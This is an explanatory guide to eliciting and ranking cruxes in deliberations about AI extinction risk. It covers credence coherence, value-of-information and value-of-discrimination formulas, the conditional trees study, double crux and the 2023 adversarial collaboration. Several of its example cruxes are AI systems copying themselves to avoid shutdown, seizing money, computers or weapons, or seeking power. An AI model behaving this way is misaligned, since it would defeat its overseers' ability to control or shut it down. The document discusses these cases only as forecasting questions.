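Even superforecasters often gave inconsistent first answers when McCaslin and colleagues surveyed them. Their answers implied that an event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone. For example, someone who gives extinction a 5% chance, the event 40%, and extinction if the event happens 25% has implied a 10% chance of both, which is twice their figure for extinction. The survey software flagged such answers and prompted people to revise them.

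That check misses another mistake that is easy to make. Suppose Leo gives the same three numbers as Kavita, but says that if the event doesn't happen he will stay at 10%, because "nothing will have changed". His answers imply an overall credence of 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%, or 14%, not 10%. He has treated the event not happening as no evidence at all, although he thought it had a one in five chance of happening.

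The facilitator should use Leo's numbers and let him decide which to change: "Picture 100 ways the future could go. You expect this event in 20 of them, and extinction in 6 of those 20. You gave extinction a 10% chance in the other 80, which adds 8 more. That makes 14 extinctions, but you started with 10. Which of your numbers seems least right?" Leo can make his numbers consistent in several ways.

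| Number he changes | From | To | What he would be saying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall credence | 10% | 14% | The risk is higher than he first thought |
| Credence if the event doesn't happen | 10% | 5% | Its absence would reassure him |
| Credence if the event happens | 30% | 10% | The event isn't a crux for him |
| Probability of the event | 20% | 0% | It won't happen |

Leo can also change several numbers a little. The facilitator shouldn't suggest which change to make or insist that the numbers agree exactly. If Leo settles on 6% for the case without the event, his numbers imply 10.8%, which is close enough to 10%.

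A participant may also say that either outcome would raise her credence. Nadia's credence is 10%. If governments pass strict AI laws by 2030, she would raise it to 15%, because they must have seen something frightening. If they don't, she would raise it to 12%, because nobody would be restraining the companies. Whatever probability she gives to the laws, her credence should already be between 12% and 15%. As *Understanding Eliezer's any fact would move me in the same* explains, someone who expects almost any news to push them the same way should move that way now. One of its readers compares failing to do so to expecting some setback in a project but planning as if there will be none.

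Splitting the event by what prompted the laws may also help Nadia. Laws that follow a serious accident might raise her credence, while precautionary laws might lower it.

People make similar mistakes in other settings. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) discusses a study by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir in which 54% of people would buy a holiday in Hawaii if they had passed an exam and 57% if they had failed, but only 32% would buy it before they knew the result. If the same people had answered all three questions consistently, the last figure would have been between 54% and 57%. The study measured choices rather than credences, but it seems that uncertainty makes it harder to think through either outcome. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition* reports that even most of its author's fellow Bayesians got a question about expected updating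 wrong. Facilitators should therefore treat incoherent answers as normal.

Participants whose numbers are coherent may still predict their own reactions poorly. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked Princeton undergraduates about swing states in the 1992 US presidential election. Some saw on a website that Bill Clinton had won (or lost) one state, then gave the probability that he had done the same in another, which averaged 64%. Students who only supposed the first result averaged 53%, close to the 51% from students who heard nothing about the first state. Learning a fact apparently affected people more than imagining it, so Kavita may go well above 30% if her event happens. The groups had only 20 students each and the subject was far from AI, but facilitators could still ask participants to picture the news report before they give P(U|c).

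### Evidence, arguments and other reasons

Participants often answer with something other than a new observation, such as an argument they want to hear. One says, "I'd go higher if somebody could explain how software could kill people who can unplug it." An argument draws out the consequences of things people may already know, while evidence is a new observation that is more or less likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The difference matters for planning because someone at the deliberation may be able to give her the argument that afternoon, while evidence may take years to arrive.

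Karger and colleagues found in the 2022 tournament that arguments about AI risk did little to change minds, at least among people who had already thought about it. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. This evidence came from outside the project and concerned how society responds to the risk.

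But people can use arguments to decide which evidence to look for. The sceptics in that project mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but said they would update if real AI systems showed the dangerous abilities that the theory predicts. An explanation of how something could happen can also be evidence in itself. Baron's example is the claim that electromagnetic fields cause cancer, which is more believable if living tissue contains particles that respond to magnets. The participant who asked about unplugging software made a reasonable request for such an explanation.

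Other answers concern trust, values or what other people think, and facilitators can often turn them into something usable.

| Answer | Kind of reason | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| "If an AI copied itself to avoid being shut down" | Evidence | Ask for a date and the probabilities |
| "If someone explained how it could kill everyone" | Argument | Put it on the list for discussion |
| "If someone other than the companies said so" | Trust | Ask who, and what they would have to report |
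| "If I had grandchildren" | Values | Ask whether the risk would be likelier or just matter more |
| "If most people who think like me changed their minds" | Peers | Ask what they would probably have learned |

The answer about trust can become a good crux once the participant names a source, such as an independent laboratory that publishes a test result. The answer about grandchildren belongs with the questions about priorities, because grandchildren don't make extinction more or less likely.

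Peers' opinions are harder to classify. For both groups in the adversarial collaboration, whether their peers would update by 2030 was a highly informative crux. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this could be deference, but think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new information. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* reports that people usually move towards a consensus on other subjects too, by an amount that depends on how knowable they think the claim is. Deferring to well-informed peers is often sensible, but the group will learn more if the facilitator asks what those peers might have seen.

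### When nothing would change someone's mind

A participant who says that nothing would change her mind is at least consistent if her credence is exactly 0% or 100%. No event she considers possible can raise a credence of 0%, because her credence in the outcome, P(U), must be at least P(c) × P(U|c), where c is the event. Few people mean 0% or 100% literally. A facilitator can ask someone who wrote 0% whether they would still say so after an AI-designed virus had killed half of humanity. If not, their true credence is above zero, and "1 in X" may express it better.

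People with extreme credences may also be unable to meet the interview's 10% minimum. Field cites the AI researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. An event with a 10% chance can't take someone from 99% to below 90%, because that person gives only a 1% chance to avoiding catastrophe. McCaslin and colleagues point out that someone at one in a million can give at most a 1 in 1,000 chance to ever learning something that raises their credence to 0.1%. It would be unfair to call either person closed-minded for failing to name a likely event that would bring them to 50%. The facilitator can lower the minimum to 1% for them, or ask for a smaller change.

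Some participants with moderate credences think that nothing before 2030 will tell them much, perhaps because they expect dangerous AI only in the 2060s. This view is coherent, and facilitators can ask them about a later date instead. Others assume that they must name evidence that would change their mind completely. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) found that people who update in small steps are better forecasters, so an event that would move someone from 10% to 12% is a good answer.

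Other people really would ignore evidence. *Polarization of beliefs as a consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study in Spain, let respondents say whether strong evidence could change their minds or they would hold their view even against "irrefutable" proof. The statements ranged from "the world is about to end" to "all human beings deserve respect". Refusing to change one's mind is reasonable for the statement about respect, which expresses a value, but not for a prediction. A convener could offer the same options for claims about AI.

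Evidence may also have little effect on beliefs that have become part of a person's identity, as *Overcoming resistance to belief revision and correction of misinformation beliefs* notes. One of Kuhn's interviewees treated disagreement as a denial of their own experience. Asking what would prove "your view" wrong can make this worse, since it invites people to defend something they own. These questions are gentler:

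- Has your number ever been different, and what changed it?
- If the risk turned out to be much higher (or lower) than you think, what would you expect to see first?
- What might change the mind of a sensible person who agrees with you today?

If two or three such questions produce nothing, the facilitator should write "no event named" and move on. Worried and sceptical participants should get the same follow-up questions. If only the sceptics have to explain what would change their credences, participants will conclude that the organisers want higher numbers.

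## Measuring which evidence matters most

If 20 participants each name three events, the organisers have 60 possible cruxes, far more than a group can discuss in a day. The Forecasting Research Institute ranks cruxes with two measures. Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects the answer to a crux to change their credence. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much, on average, the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people.

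### Value of information

Kavita, the invented interviewee, put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 10%. Her event was an AI system taking control of money, computers or weapons by 2030, which she gave a 20% chance. She would raise her extinction estimate to 30% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't.

We can measure the value of these changes by comparing the log scores Kavita could expect with and without updating. Suppose the event happens and the right credence is now 30%. If she moves from 10% to 30%, her score will be 1.099 better in the 30% of cases where extinction follows and 0.251 worse in the other 70%. On average she gains 0.3 × 1.099 − 0.7 × 0.251, or 0.154.

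Statisticians call this average gain the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. It is zero if the credence stays the same, and it grows as the new credence moves away from the old one. For a new credence p and an old credence q:

KL(p‖q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

VOI weights the gain from each answer by the probability of that answer:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c)‖P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c)‖P(U))

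For Kavita's event, this comes to 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.0167, or about 0.044 nats. (A nat is the unit of information when the logarithms are natural ones.)

That number means little until we compare it with the best possible crux, an oracle who tells Kavita whether extinction will happen. The oracle's VOI equals the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain she is now:

Maximum VOI = P(U) × ln(1/P(U)) + P(not U) × ln(1/P(not U))

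At a credence of 10%, the maximum is 0.325 nats, so Kavita's crux is worth 13.6% of it. Here is the same calculation for a more dramatic event.

| | Kavita's event | Dramatic event |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | 20% | 1% |
| Credence in extinction if it happens | 30% | 60% |
| Credence in extinction if it doesn't | 5% | 9.5% |
| Gain if it happens (nats) | 0.154 | 0.751 |
| Gain if it doesn't (nats) | 0.0167 | 0.0001 |
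| VOI (nats) | 0.044 | 0.0076 |
| **Percent of maximum VOI** | **13.6%** | **2.4%** |

Kavita would learn five times as much from the dramatic event if it happened, but it almost certainly won't, and she would learn almost nothing from its absence. Likely evidence with a moderate effect can therefore be worth more than rare evidence with a large one. The dramatic event would need a probability of a little over 5% to be worth as much as her own.

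But rare evidence can be very informative to someone who thinks the risk itself is tiny. One superforecaster in a study by McCaslin and colleagues put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, gave an event a 0.5% chance, and would have raised the extinction estimate to 10% if it happened. That crux scores 25% of the maximum because half of the extinction risk this person saw was in scenarios where the event happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). The dramatic event in the table accounts for only 6% of the risk Kavita sees, and her own event accounts for 60%.

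Governments may still need to watch for events with a low VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues separately list "red flags", events that would greatly raise people's credences, however unlikely those events are. A regulator deciding which warning signs to monitor needs that list more than a ranking by VOI.

The percentage of the maximum is usually more useful than the raw score. For someone at 0.1%, even the oracle scores only 0.008 nats, so a sceptic's best crux would look worthless beside Kavita's. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the divergence alone is almost nine times as large for the second move. As a percentage of each person's maximum, the first move is larger, at 4.9% compared with 0.8%.

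Organisers can do this arithmetic with the institute's online calculator or with *voivod*, a free software package that needs only P(U), P(c) and P(U|c). The institute's reports use base-10 logarithms, so organisers need to multiply the raw scores in those reports by 2.3 to compare them with the ones here.

Decision analysts use "value of information" (VOI) in a different sense, in which information has value only if it could lead to a better choice. Jackson and Heath's *voi*, another software package, calculates this value from a model of a decision. The sceptic's crux could have a high VOI in the earlier sense but no value to a policymaker who agreed with the sceptic that a 1% risk and a 25% risk called for the same policy.

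### Value of discrimination

VOD requires a measure of how far apart two people are. Rosenberg and colleagues add together what each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's credence if the other were right. For credences p and q, the sum simplifies to the gap in probability times the gap in log odds:

D = (p − q) × (ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)))

VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement to expect once the answer is known:

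VOD = D now − (P\*(c) × D if c + (1 − P\*(c)) × D if not c)

Here P\*(c) is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event, calculated as the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means that their views should end up closer together.

Suppose Omar puts extinction at 1%. He gives Kavita's event a 5% chance, and would raise his extinction estimate to 10% if it happened and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't. Kavita's odds on the event are 0.25 and Omar's are 0.053. The square root of their product is 0.115, which gives a combined probability of 10.3% for the event. Their disagreement is 0.216 now, and would be 0.270 if the event happened and 0.103 if it didn't. The expected disagreement is 0.103 × 0.270 + 0.897 × 0.103, or 0.120, so VOD is 0.096. Resolving the crux should therefore remove 44% of their disagreement on average.

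That is unusually good. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the best crux would remove only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement.

If the event happened, Kavita and Omar would be 20 points apart instead of 9. They converge on average because the event probably won't happen, and if it doesn't, Kavita will become less worried. Petra and Ravi also start at 1%, but the same event wouldn't bring either of them closer to Kavita on average.

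| | Omar | Petra | Ravi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Credence in extinction if it happens | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Credence in extinction if it doesn't | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Percent of maximum VOI | 15% | 7% | 2.5% |
| Gap with Kavita if it happens (points) | 20 | 27 | 29.6 |
| Gap with Kavita if it doesn't (points) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| **Expected change in disagreement (D)** | **−44%** | **+5%** | **+101%** |

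Petra interprets the evidence as Kavita does, so her credence would also triple if the incident happened and halve if it didn't. The event matters to both women, but their expected gap is 0.2 × 27 + 0.8 × 4.5, or 9 points, the same as today. Ravi thinks such an incident would frighten governments into acting, so it would reassure him while alarming Kavita. Ravi and Kavita's disagreement should roughly double.

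Petra's case illustrates the general rule that VOD can't be positive if two people agree on how likely an event is. Neither of them can expect their own credence to rise or fall on average, so they can't expect the gap between them to shrink. A convener who wants people to converge should therefore look for alarming events that the worried participants consider much more likely than the sceptics do, because the outcome will probably surprise one side.

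### The conditional trees study

From May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews like Kavita's produce more informative questions than those forecasters already had. They turned the ideas from their 24 interviews into 75 forecasting questions.

Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers, among other criteria, to choose a shorter list, and the same eight people rated those questions again, spending about 20 minutes on each. In the end they rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where anyone can make forecasts. Eleven experts who were more worried about AI each rated three or six questions, chosen at random from a list that included only two of the popular ones. The superforecasters' average credence in AI-caused extinction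 by 2100 was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%.

The table shows seven of the interview questions and the two platform questions that both groups rated. Scores are average percentages of maximum VOI. "Alignment" means making an AI system's goals match what people intend.

| Question (shortened) | By | Likelihood (superforecasters) | Score (superforecasters) | Score (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
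| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6% | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 3.00% |
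| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 38% | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Platform: an AI passes for human in a well-known Turing test bet | 2030 | 43% | 0.27% | 0.15% |
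| Platform: a machine outscores human graduate students in a broad exam | 2040 | 53% | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than all ten platform questions. The best platform question, whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the two sets were equally good). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .10).

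The comparison favours the interviews in some ways. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that people who write questions for forecasting platforms usually aren't trying to find out what would change anyone's mind about extinction. The researchers also picked most of their own questions because they did well in the quick round, but picked the platform questions for popularity. The study therefore suggests that a deliberate search for informative questions works better than borrowing popular ones. It doesn't show whether an easier search, such as asking people to send in ideas, would do just as well.

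The result also comes only from superforecasters. The experts gave the platform question about human-level machines their third-highest score. They found questions about alignment particularly informative, while the superforecasters favored questions about visible harm. Questions about later events also scored higher among experts, averaging 5.9% for 2050–2070 and 0.63% for 2030 (p = .043). A convener who hopes to follow up within five years may therefore find few strong cruxes for worried experts.

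The method takes a lot of work. The researchers needed 24 interviews of about an hour each, a team to write questions, and people to rate them. Rating 23 questions at 20 minutes each takes one person nearly eight hours. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions, so they got shorter surveys. McCaslin and colleagues suggest developing only one or two questions per interview in future, and using language models or paid crowds to write and filter them.

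### How far to trust a ranking

With only eight people, one answer can change the ranking of the questions. The superforecaster with the 0.5% event gave a score of 25% to the question about people being shut out of money and voting, which accounts for most of that question's 3.55% average. Without that score, the average would be about 0.5%. The ranking would change, but the main result would hold, since the interview questions for 2030 would still be roughly six times as informative as the platform ones.

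The question about a million deaths also ranked top because of one person's answers. This explains why the two highest scores went to events the group thought fairly unlikely. To test the ranking, the researchers repeatedly resampled the existing answers at random. The question about shutting down a power-seeking AI beat other questions about 2050–2070 in 87% of comparisons, while the question about a million deaths won only 67% of its comparisons. McCaslin and colleagues defend using averages because an unusual answer in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is possible, but a group of eight is too small to show whether an unusual answer represents a faction or is a mistake.

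People's answers also changed between the two rounds. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the quick scores and the careful ones was only 0.03. In the quick round, every superforecaster who rated the question about deep-learning revenue gave answers that implied it was worthless, but in the careful round it ranked second among the 2030 questions. The correlation for later questions was 0.99, though this may be largely due to one person who gave an extreme answer both times.

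Small probabilities make the problem worse. If the superforecaster at 0.1% had said the event would raise their estimate to 2% instead of 10%, the score would have fallen from 25% to 2.7%. Few people can say with any confidence whether 2% or 10% is right.

Organisers shouldn't guess participants' ratings for them. In the quick round, five colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well stood in for them. On the 2030 questions, the colleagues' ratings were strongly negatively correlated with those the experts later gave. The experts' second-highest-rated question was one the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half of the list.

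Scores for separate cruxes can't be added up, because many of the events would tend to happen together. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk under all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. If all four events happened, their average credence would be 10.7 times as high, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times its current level. Multiplying the average increases they gave for each event separately would imply a rise of about 1,400 times, putting the risk above 100%. Extreme individual answers inflate that figure, but the events also overlap as evidence. Once people know that AI has killed a million people, they learn less from hearing that developers had to shut down a power-seeking system.

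The exercise may have changed people's credences too. Two of the seven raised their overall estimates between the main survey and this one, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Several months had passed, so the news could also explain the increases.

VOI measures how much people say they would change their estimates, and students in the Princeton experiment changed theirs more when they learned a fact than when they only supposed it. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking participants again once the 2030 questions resolve. Until then, a high score shows that someone considers a question important, but not that the answer will change their mind.

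Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that "conditional on this event" can mean "if only this changed" or "taking into account everything this would tell you about the world". Nadia used the second meaning when she said that strict AI laws would raise her credence. VOI also depends on that meaning, which is another reason to have participants picture the news report before they answer.

### A version for a public event

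Few members of the public will want to give three probabilities for each of a dozen events, so they can sort cards instead. The organisers write one event on each card, and each participant places the cards on a grid by how likely they think the event is and how much it would change their credence.

| If it happened, my credence would… | About 1 in 50 | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
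| Rise or fall by half | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Double | 2 | 10 | 33 |
| Be five times as high | 8 | 40 | Impossible |

The score is the probability of the event times the relative change in credence, multiplied by 100. If an event has a 1 in 10 chance of happening and would make someone's credence five times as high, the relative change is 4 and the score is 0.1 × 4 × 100, or 40. For a person who starts at 10%, the grid puts the eight possible squares in almost the same order as the full formula does. The exception is the rare event that would make their credence five times as high, which the formula ranks third and the grid fifth, so organisers should review cards in that square a second time.

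A card in the "impossible" square means a participant has rated the event and extinction together as more likely than extinction alone. A facilitator can ask the participant to move the card.

Participants whose credence is above 20% can't use the bottom row, because five times their credence is more than 100%. They should focus on events that would lower their credence. If nearly everyone expects an event to happen, the organisers should rewrite the card to describe the event not happening, since that would be more informative.

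The organisers can then count how many people gave each card a score of 10 or more, so that one extreme answer can't put a card at the top. A group of 40 people is also large enough to reveal a faction. If five people give a card a score of 40 and the rest give it 1, it deserves a short discussion even though it matters to few people. The organisers should clip together cards for events that would usually happen together, so that the group doesn't spend an hour on each version of the same worry.

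To find cruxes that might narrow the disagreement, the organisers can give red stickers to the more worried half of the group and blue ones to the less worried half, and ask everyone to mark the column they chose. An alarming card with red stickers under "1 in 3" and blue ones under "1 in 50" is a good candidate. If both colours fall in the same column, the answer may still matter to everyone, but it probably won't narrow the gap between the two halves.

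This is enough to choose four or five cards to discuss, but not to decide which of them matters most. If two cards are within a few votes of each other, the group may as well pick the one it would rather discuss.

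## Organising discussion between people who disagree

A group that has picked its cruxes can still make little progress if people debate them by each defending a side. Adversarial collaboration, double crux and restating the other side's case instead give two people who disagree a task to do together.

### Designing a test together

Scientists who disagree usually run their own experiments and criticise each other's. In an adversarial collaboration, they design decisive tests together, according to *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the term to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

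The two sides need theories that make different predictions, and they often need a neutral umpire. Each side first shows that it can describe the other's view fairly. Before they run the study, they agree which results would move each of them towards the other's view.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Few scientists abandoned their theory, but many gained a more nuanced view, such as a better idea of when each side's intuition holds. These are the scientists' own reports, and people whose projects collapsed may have been less willing to answer.

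Agreeing on a test is often the hard part. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness. One theory may predict a result confidently while another needs extra assumptions to predict anything, so its supporters can blame those assumptions if the prediction fails. The sides may also settle for a test that every theory can make a prediction about, even if it is peripheral to some of them. Disputes about extinction are especially prone to these problems because nobody can run the experiment, so the sides have to look for near-term events that bear on the question indirectly.

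### Looking for a double crux

Double crux needs only two people, some paper and perhaps an hour. Suppose Kavita puts the chance of AI-caused extinction before 2100 at 10% and Omar puts it at 1%.

1. Each writes down, alone, the beliefs that keep their number where it is.
2. They compare lists and ask of each belief, "If you found out this was wrong, where would your number go?" If it would stay put, they cross the belief out.
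3. They look for a belief that they disagree about and that would move them both. Omar thinks developers will always be able to switch off a misbehaving AI system, and Kavita doubts it.
4. They ask each other why, and repeat the search until they reach something that somebody could check. Omar assumes that advanced systems can run only in a few known data centres. Kavita thinks one could copy itself to other computers and keep running there, which an independent laboratory could test.

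The pair should put numbers on the belief they found in step 3.

| | Kavita | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that developers can always switch AI systems off | 30% | 90% |
| Credence in extinction if they can | 3% | 0.4% |
| Credence in extinction if they can't | 13% | 6% |
| Overall credence in extinction | 10% | 1% |

The two participants' credences are now 9 points apart. The gap would shrink to 2.6 points if they learned that developers can always switch AI systems off, and to 7 if they learned that developers can't always do so. Unless someone already knows the answer, they will leave still disagreeing, but with a question they both accept and a record of how each expects to react to it being answered.

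A crux is a single reason that would substantially change a person's credence if it were refuted. People who hold a view for many weak reasons don't have one, so searching for it fails. The search also tends to go badly in front of an audience, because participants who name a crux show their opponents which reason to attack.

Two people can also agree on a question and understand it differently. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of whether an AI will resist being shut down. If the answer is "yes", a worried person may picture a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may picture an incident that only technically meets the criteria. Detailed criteria don't always prevent this. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2023 project complained that one criterion was much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers.

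Double crux does not appear to have been tested in a controlled trial. The closest evidence comes from the same 2023 project, in which pairs of opponents held about 35 hour-long moderated calls and spent part of each call looking for cruxes. The calls, an online forum and the researchers' own suggestions produced roughly 250 ideas for cruxes. Based on participants' forecasts, one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, so strong cruxes may be rare even when able people search hard.

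### Restating the other side's case

Two people who disagree can take turns restating each other's view, an exercise that writers often credit to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Suppose Omar explains his view to Kavita for five minutes. She repeats it in her own words, and he tells her what she left out or got wrong. She tries again until he says, "Yes, that's what I think." Then they swap. They end up with a statement of each view that its holder has approved and a list of the misunderstandings they cleared up. Kavita's version should include Omar's credence and what would change it, because otherwise she may describe his reasons perfectly and still think he puts the risk at zero.

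Kavita can pass by repeating Omar's phrases, and Omar can block the exercise by never accepting her summary. The economist Bryan Caplan's "ideological Turing test" is harder to cheat. Kavita writes as if she were a sceptic, and real sceptics try to pick out her text from several genuine ones. This is too slow for an ordinary event, but a facilitator can get some of the benefit by asking a second sceptic to judge her summary. The facilitator should also say at the start that restating a view doesn't concede anything, or some people will refuse to do it well.

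### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project used elements of all three techniques. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics who had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The team also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. It found this second group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

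The work ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, at three to ten hours a week. To prepare, the sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in the subject. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes. Between calls they argued on the forum, where moderators stepped in when an exchange turned combative.

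Every two weeks the researchers also turned about 11 of the best ideas into questions, and participants spent around ten minutes answering each one. The researchers then rewrote the most promising questions in a stricter form, and participants spent about an hour on each. In total, the researchers collected quick forecasts on 33 questions and careful forecasts on four.

| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
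|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 AI safety and generalist researchers |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median credence, start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median credence, end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean credence, start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean credence, end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range, start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range, end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

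The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log odds. It is unclear whether the sceptics became more worried, because their median estimate rose while their mean fell. Five of them raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typo.

Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI. Only one of the other three gave a reason that looks like an argument about the size of the risk, which was how often other species have died out since humans arose. So eight weeks of discussion changed few minds, if any, about the danger itself.

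The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain much of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, starting with the possibility that the groups hadn't understood each other. At the end, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side and sorted the answers into themes. The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case covered five of its six themes, including the difficulty of making AI systems' goals match ours and the pressure on companies to be careless. It left out the sixth, that survival also requires many things to go right.

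The concerned group's summary covered about four of the sceptics' six themes. It left out the lack of evidence that AI systems would want to harm people, which one or two individuals did mention, and the claim that 2100 is too soon. These omissions matter because the researchers think AI's goals and timing are two of the four issues that divide the groups. However, each person gave only three arguments, so people may have known more than they wrote.

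The researchers, not the participants, judged whether the summaries matched. During the project, nobody asked the sceptics or the concerned group whether the other side understood their arguments, and some participants complained that it had misunderstood them. The groups could probably outline each other's case, but it is unknown whether a typical participant could do so to an opponent's satisfaction.

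A second possible explanation, that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, seems to account for little of the dispute. Even learning the answer to the crux that would narrow the gap most, about an AI that can replicate itself and avoid shutdown, would on average bring a typical pair only from 22.7 points apart to 21.5. The institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them together, since otherwise they would already disagree less.

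The full report gives an example of two people who disagree widely now but will almost agree by 2030, whatever happens. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would move to 90% if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and to below 1% if it doesn't, but Alice gives the transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. The real participants either had no question that would resolve their disagreement in this way or didn't find it.

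The third explanation, that the groups disagreed about the longer term, has the most support. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in over 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people and that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its mental ones. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

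The researchers also asked about a wider set of harms from AI: extinction, a halving of the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these harms happens | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The headline figures for the next thousand years, 30% and 40%, match 100% minus the last row. The sceptics' other three medians add up to almost 40% rather than 30%, because medians of separate answers don't have to sum to 100%. The groups may therefore be even closer than the headline figures suggest.

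The first row also suggests why the gap shrank. The concerned group's odds on existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 200 times the sceptics'. Counting the wider harms before 2100 reduces that ratio to about 6.5, and extending the period to 3023 reduces it to 1.6. In percentage points, however, the wider harms increase the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period narrows it, to 10. A convener could show a divided group a table like this early on. People who thought they disagreed about whether AI is dangerous may find that they disagree mainly about how soon and how completely things would go wrong.

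### Trust, long arguments and who took part

The fourth explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

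Readers of the institute's summary disputed this last point. One said that relying on long arguments only counts as a worldview if the concerned group trusts them on other subjects too, since otherwise it could be special pleading. Another thought this reliance came with the position, because a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it would occur. A third accepted that but didn't think it helped, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one had failed to persuade people with a good forecasting record.

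Superforecasters' record on AI makes the third reader's point less convincing. When the institute checked the 2022 tournament three years later, the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts had. This is only weak evidence about whether advanced AI will be dangerous, but it weakens the case for treating the sceptics as neutral judges of the argument. The first reader's question is easier to settle. Researchers could give both groups multi-step arguments on unrelated subjects where the outcome is known, and see who trusts the arguments and who is right.

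The institute also raises the possibility that the two groups differed in personality. The sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and were very communicative by email, which may mean they were more conscientious. But each group had just 11 people, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, so practice at forecasting projects could explain this behaviour just as well.

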